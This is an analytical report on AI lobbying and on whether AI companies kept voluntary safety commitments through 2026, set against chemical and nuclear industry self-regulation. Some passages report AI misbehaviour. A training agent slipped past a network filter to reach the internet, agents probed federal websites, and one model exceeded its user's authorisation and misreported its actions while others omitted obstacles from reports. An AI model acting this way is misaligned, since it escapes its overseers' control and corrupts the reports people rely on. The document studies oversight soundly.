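Billy Perrigo of Time obtained a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in 2022 and described it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, and a later draft of the AI Act did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. By the time the article appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation. The final Act gave general-purpose models their own set of duties, so OpenAI got at most part of what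 it may have wanted.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted more than 3,400 people who lobbied the US government on AI in 2023, over twice as many as in 2022 (*Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, 2024). About 85% worked for companies or business groups. The count includes lobbyists for banks and hospitals as well as for AI developers. It comes from official disclosure forms, which show who lobbied but rarely what they asked for.

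The companies also back opposing sides in politics. Brockman, who signed the Accord for OpenAI, gave $25 million with his wife to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes separate state laws on AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. It is therefore misleading to talk about what "the industry" wants from a forum.

#### Testing the charge against the record

The evidence of direct agenda-setting is strongest for the Accord. Zuckerberg and Huang had reportedly opposed the supervised standards body proposed in a draft White House order. After that plan stalled, Zuckerberg wrote the first version of a voluntary text and Huang found supporters for it. On the same day, an attempt to pass compulsory reviews failed in the Senate.

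Even here, Carpenter and Moss's test leaves room for doubt. Trump already opposed new restrictions, so he might have chosen a voluntary approach without Zuckerberg's help. Nobody has shown that the Accord cost the Senate bill any votes either. It is reasonable to suspect influence on the law, but only the influence on the text is well documented.

The case against the Insight Forums is weaker. Eight months passed between the first meeting and the roadmap, and no law followed, but Congress often fails to legislate on technology. It has debated a general privacy law for many years without passing one. The forums may have slowed the push for licensing somewhat, since the Hawley–Blumenthal framework was ready before the first meeting.

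In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act through an open letter rather than a forum. The European Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, including the stop-button duty. The postponement took effect in July 2026 and delays that duty until December 2027 at the earliest. The Commission also had its own reason for the delay, because the technical standards meant to support the rules were late.

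#### The reply about knowledge

Defenders of the forums answer that officials cannot write workable rules by themselves, and they have some good examples. Officials chose the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2023, and by 2026 several of Anthropic's leading models had been trained with less. In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted on a report about Fable 5 that Anthropic's own tests quickly gave reason to doubt. CAISI is also very small for the field it has to cover.

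This is a good argument for asking the companies what they know, but not for letting them write the text or for holding the meeting in private. A company that explains its models to an open committee gives the same technical facts, and a competitor or an academic can correct them. In a closed meeting, a senator cannot easily tell which facts the guests left out.

The European code shows that officials can separate supplying information from drafting the rules. The developers supplied much of the information, but independent chairs wrote the code and published each draft, so outsiders could see what had changed and complain about it. With the Accord, one of the regulated companies, a competitor of the others, wrote the draft and circulated it privately, so the public saw only the final version.

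The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested remedies such as more technical staff in government, research funding from outside the companies, more openness about who meets whom, and better access for civil society. More technical staff would probably be the most useful for a safety brake, because officials who can test a model do not have to take the developer's word for whether it should be stopped.

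### Which promises became law

| Forum | Did companies promise a brake? | What became law |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | No | Reporting of test results by executive order, until January 2025 |
| Insight Forums, 2023 | No | No law on frontier models |
| Bletchley, 2023 | No | Nothing directly |
| Seoul, 2024 | Yes, above thresholds they set themselves | Publishing and following a safety framework, in California and New York |
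| EU code of practice, 2025 | Yes, above a level of risk they set themselves | The AI Act's duties were already law; the code remains voluntary |
| CAISI agreements and the 2 June order | No | Nothing that obliges a developer to take part |
| The Accord, September 2026 | No | Nothing so far |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Yes, a means of shutdown | Nothing so far |

Only the publishing part of the Seoul promise reached American law. Neither state's law requires a developer to put a halt clause in its framework. California law binds a company to its halt clause if it keeps one, but leaves a company that never wrote one free to continue development. This gives the most cautious companies the strictest duties and a reason to promise less.

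The FRONTIER Act would partly correct this by having outside verifiers judge whether a framework is good enough. It would also make the Accord's outside audit a legal requirement for large developers. The Accord's signatories have already accepted in writing that such a requirement may make sense "over time", so they will find it harder to argue in Congress that an audit is unworkable.

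## Whether companies keep safety promises that cost them

AI companies have mostly kept the safety promises that required little sacrifice, such as publishing what their models can do. Promises to stop work or hold back a product are harder to judge, because until 2026 hardly any company had to make a serious sacrifice to keep one. That year OpenAI paused its research twice and cancelled a model, while Anthropic withdrew its best-known promise.

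### Scores for the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by summer 2024. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models by attacking them, or limits which staff can access the model weights. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, agreeing on 363 of the 480 scores (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest. The team counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

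| Company | Indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each |
| Adobe, Cohere, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% to 43% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were closer to what the earlier signatories already did. If so, part of a high score reflects things a company would have done anyway.

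Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the White House promise that matters most for a brake. Eleven companies scored zero. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits its other results. Five companies scored above zero and none above two thirds, so the average cannot exceed 21%. Companies scored best on marking AI-generated sound and pictures, with an average of 92%. Half of them got full marks there because they make no models that produce either.

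A low score does not prove that a company broke its word. Wang and colleagues treated silence as failure, but a company may guard its model weights well and have good reasons not to describe how. The indicators also carry equal weight, so a programme to train students counts for as much as one to catch staff who steal. The researchers did not score the companies' behaviour before they signed, so it is unclear whether the promises changed anything.

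A more basic limit is that none of the study's 30 indicators covers whether a company held back a model, because no White House promise required that. OpenAI's 83% is therefore a score for testing, disclosure and research. OpenAI missed five points, including one for giving its trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection earned that point.

### Trackers of the Seoul promises

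The Seoul commitments of 2024 included a promise to hold back, and they required each company to publish a safety framework by February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 16 original signatories and four later ones, and lists 12 companies with published policies. GovAI also counted 12 in early 2026. If all 12 are signatories, 60% of signatories have published the framework they promised. This figure counts weak and strong frameworks equally.

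The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, also examined the contents of the frameworks. Just after the deadline, it found that most of the 16 original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet at least one part of the promise. This standard is strict, because a company that left out one element fails along with one that published nothing. The finding is nearly two years old, and several frameworks have changed since.

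The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades companies on their safety practices, whether or not they promised them. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts assessed eight developers on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers got a D or D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI far more capable than people. The grades depend on the judgement of a small panel, and the institute campaigns for much tighter limits on AI. But the ranking resembles the one Wang and colleagues produced with a different method.

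All these studies rely heavily on what companies publish about themselves. None can show how a company would behave if its framework required it to stop while a competitor was close behind.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring.

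Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. But some restrictions lasted longer than two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, and many jobs involving Astra had to wait for more secure machines, which went to safety research first. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a figure.

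OpenAI's pause is more impressive because it stopped some of its most valuable work while its closest rival kept going. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had insisted only days before the pause that its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue. But by 2 September, Fortune was reporting a training pause at Anthropic too. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

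Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune observed that they seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. An investor who has just read about AI agents breaking into other companies may well prefer a developer that stops to fix the problem. The pauses could still be sincere, but they helped the companies as well as setting them back.

The August pause was also less voluntary than it looks, because OpenAI's framework calls for a halt at the Critical level and California can penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework. But OpenAI did not mention the law in its announcement, and it could have rewritten the framework.

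On 20 September, an agent in training got past OpenAI's network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. Its stated reason, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), was that the incident had invalidated its safety case, the written argument that the work was safe enough to continue. That argument had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

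This is how a safety case should work, with a failed assumption leading to a halt before anyone has proved serious harm. OpenAI promised to resume only after it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system again in tests. It decided for itself that it had met those conditions and ended the pause on 1 October.

Public attention may have hastened OpenAI's decision to pause training. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites over the summer. The pressure did not come from President Trump, who told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

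ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for developers stayed available throughout, according to 北京商报. The halt therefore delayed future products without cutting off sales of existing ones. It lasted 11 days at most, since OpenAI stopped only one run at first. Including the two weeks in the summer, OpenAI suspended some of its frontier research for 25 days.

### The model OpenAI decided not to sell

On 28 September, while that halt was still in force, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

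*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what its user had authorised, and the other whether it reported truthfully what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in tasks the model carries out without help. By cancelling the model, OpenAI gave up that improvement, which was the feature most likely to sell.

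This is the best evidence from OpenAI's actions in 2026 that a company can turn down revenue for safety's sake. OpenAI had paid for the training, the launch was weeks away, and no official had ordered it to stop. But OpenAI gave up less than a company normally would by losing a flagship. Gangwar notes that it had released GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna the same month, so it had new models to sell. An agent that exceeds its instructions and hides what it did is also a bad product, and a business that gave one access to its accounts would soon complain.

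The gap also ended soon, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. The weakness is related to one of the two that had stopped GPT-6.1, but this time OpenAI judged it acceptable. That decision may have been right, since the models had improved in other ways. But outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard, because it both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

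### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise

In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing mainly that if a careful developer stops alone, careless ones will set the pace of AI development. In a post accompanying the new policy, Anthropic also explained why two and a half years of experience had changed its mind.

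One difficulty was telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty made it hard to argue that others should act.

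Anthropic had also expected governments to be doing more by then, but found that they had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The safeguards at the top of its scale looked impossible for one company to provide. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

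Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", in remarks quoted by Futurism. Semafor cites a board member who described the old policy as tying oneself to the mast. The comparison fits the critics' case as well, because Ulysses had his crew tie him up so that he could not change his mind when he heard the sirens.

GovAI's analysis shows that Anthropic's promise always had exceptions. The first version of the policy let the company relax its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people still took the promise to be firm, and GovAI faults the company for not correcting them.

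GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but came to accept most of it. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. A promise to stop at a threshold also gives a company a reason to deny reaching it, and without that promise the company can admit the danger more freely. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and began publishing regular risk reports. But the researchers think a report admitting unacceptable risk will alarm far fewer people than a halt would have.

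In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless from any developer.

Anthropic said that when it changed the policy, the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop while careless ones carry on, had not yet arisen. The company withdrew the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind, which is useful evidence about what it would have chosen. But in the following months, Anthropic paused some training and then postponed a model by six weeks, although its new policy did not clearly require either step. A company's promises can therefore be a poor guide to its conduct, because it may do less than it promised or more.

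### The November statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning the world about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed to the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (November 2026).

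The statement is good evidence that Anthropic has lost trust, but weaker evidence about how its safeguards compare with anyone else's. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably had different complaints. Anthropic was about to ask investors for money, so the share sale will test the claim that reputation keeps companies careful. If the shares sell just as well, dropping a safety promise will have cost Anthropic little in the market.

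### The three dismissals at OpenAI

A company's promises depend on employees being willing to report when it is about to break one. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dispute.

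OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

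Both accounts could be partly true. A company that trains frontier models has secrets worth protecting, and an employee can break a reasonable rule for a good reason. To decide between them, an independent reviewer would have to see the messages, the rules and how OpenAI treated similar breaches in other departments.

Whoever is right about the dismissals, an employee who notices a skipped test now has to wonder whether mentioning it to an evaluator could end their career. The rules for embedded evaluators that OpenAI published five weeks later could clarify what staff may say. But the rules come from the company that dismissed the three researchers, and no outside body can overrule how it interprets them.

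### Responsible Care and the nuclear operators

Older industries have longer records. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, leaked poisonous gas that killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a programme that committed its members to codes on pollution, accidents and openness towards neighbours. Members reported on their own progress without outside audits and faced no effective penalty for neglecting the codes.

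Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed more than 3,000 American plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that factories must report to the government, weighted by how poisonous each chemical is. They compared each plant's releases with those expected for its size and line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join, and members improved more slowly than companies outside the programme.

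Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison cannot fully separate the programme's effect from other differences between members and non-members. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar result with later data and a method designed to deal with that problem. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) estimates that the programme raised participating plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. Membership may have protected some companies from pressure to do better.

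The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident at participating plants by more than two thirds. Preventing accidents also protected the companies, because an explosion destroys their own equipment and kills their own workers, whereas most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. If AI developers behave similarly, they will try harder to stop an agent from wrecking their own systems than to prevent harm that would fall mainly on strangers.

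America's nuclear operators did better overall. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. About every two years, INPO sends a team, including engineers from other companies, to each plant to watch the staff at work and grade the plant from 1 to 5. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO announced the grades to a closed meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to face the others. The industry's mutual insurer also considered the grades when setting premiums.

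Shame and insurance were not always enough. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the plant's owner much harder, and the owner's top executives left the following year. Rees argues that INPO's influence depended on the regulator, because operators listened to their peers partly to avoid a government order.

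American reactors ran at under 60% of their capacity in 1980 and at around 90% by the early 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. The improvement was not all due to INPO, since the regulator also became stricter over the same years. Researchers cannot isolate INPO's effect by comparing members with non-members, because every operator belonged to it. INPO and the regulator also both missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. By the time workers found the hole in 2002, acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, and only a thin inner lining held back the pressure.

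#### Which of the conditions AI has

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | None required | Every plant, about every two years | Invited evaluators at some companies; the Accord's auditors due by 31 December |
| A price for poor results | No effective penalty | Peer pressure and higher premiums | None under the Accord; fines in California for breaking a published framework |
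| A regulator able to stop the activity | Yes for illegal pollution, but not for breaking the codes | Yes | In the EU, by requesting withdrawal; no American law written for the purpose |
| Full membership | No | Yes | No |
| Members can afford to share and wait | They competed | They mostly had separate local markets | They compete fiercely |

AI developers partly share one of the conditions that helped INPO: a failure at one company hurts the others. After the Hugging Face attack, legislators proposed rules for the whole industry, just as the public had turned against every reactor after Three Mile Island. But AI companies can also gain from a rival's trouble. If OpenAI withdraws a model, its users can switch to Anthropic's the same day, whereas a nuclear operator in Pennsylvania did not gain customers when a plant in Ohio closed.

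Inspection is developing quickly, and governments could pass laws to create a penalty and a regulator, but they cannot easily give AI companies separate markets like those of nuclear operators. Until the other conditions are in place, the Accord looks more like Responsible Care with an auditor added. The auditor is an improvement, since the chemical companies of the 1990s could grade themselves, but its value will depend on what happens after a bad report.

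### Short pauses and lost leads

OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they will stop some work for days or weeks when they find a specific fault they know how to repair. OpenAI's fault in September was a hole in a network filter, which engineers can close and test. OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems appear. This is somewhat reassuring for a government that wants developers to react quickly to accidents, at least where the developer notices the fault and the public learns of it.

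Giving up a lead would be a much larger sacrifice than OpenAI's two pauses. If a company found that its best model deceives people and that nobody knew how to correct this, it might have to wait a year or more, with no date for resuming, while competitors released better products. OpenAI's pauses totaled 25 days and were not complete stops. Even a complete stop of that length would last just over a quarter of the three months by which the best open-weight model trails the leaders. OpenAI has not published what it lost by pausing, so outsiders cannot tell whether the pauses changed its position against Anthropic or Google.

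The companies doubt they would make such a sacrifice alone. Anthropic writes in its policy that it "cannot commit" to following its strictest recommendations on its own. On 30 November OpenAI argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI asked for common limits instead, but did not specify the first limit or the evidence needed to pass it.

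These statements are convenient for companies that would rather keep going, but they are consistent with the clauses about rivals in both companies' frameworks. A clear counterexample would be a developer that kept a finished model off the market for many months while a competitor sold an equally capable one. None of the pauses and delays of 2026 came close to that.
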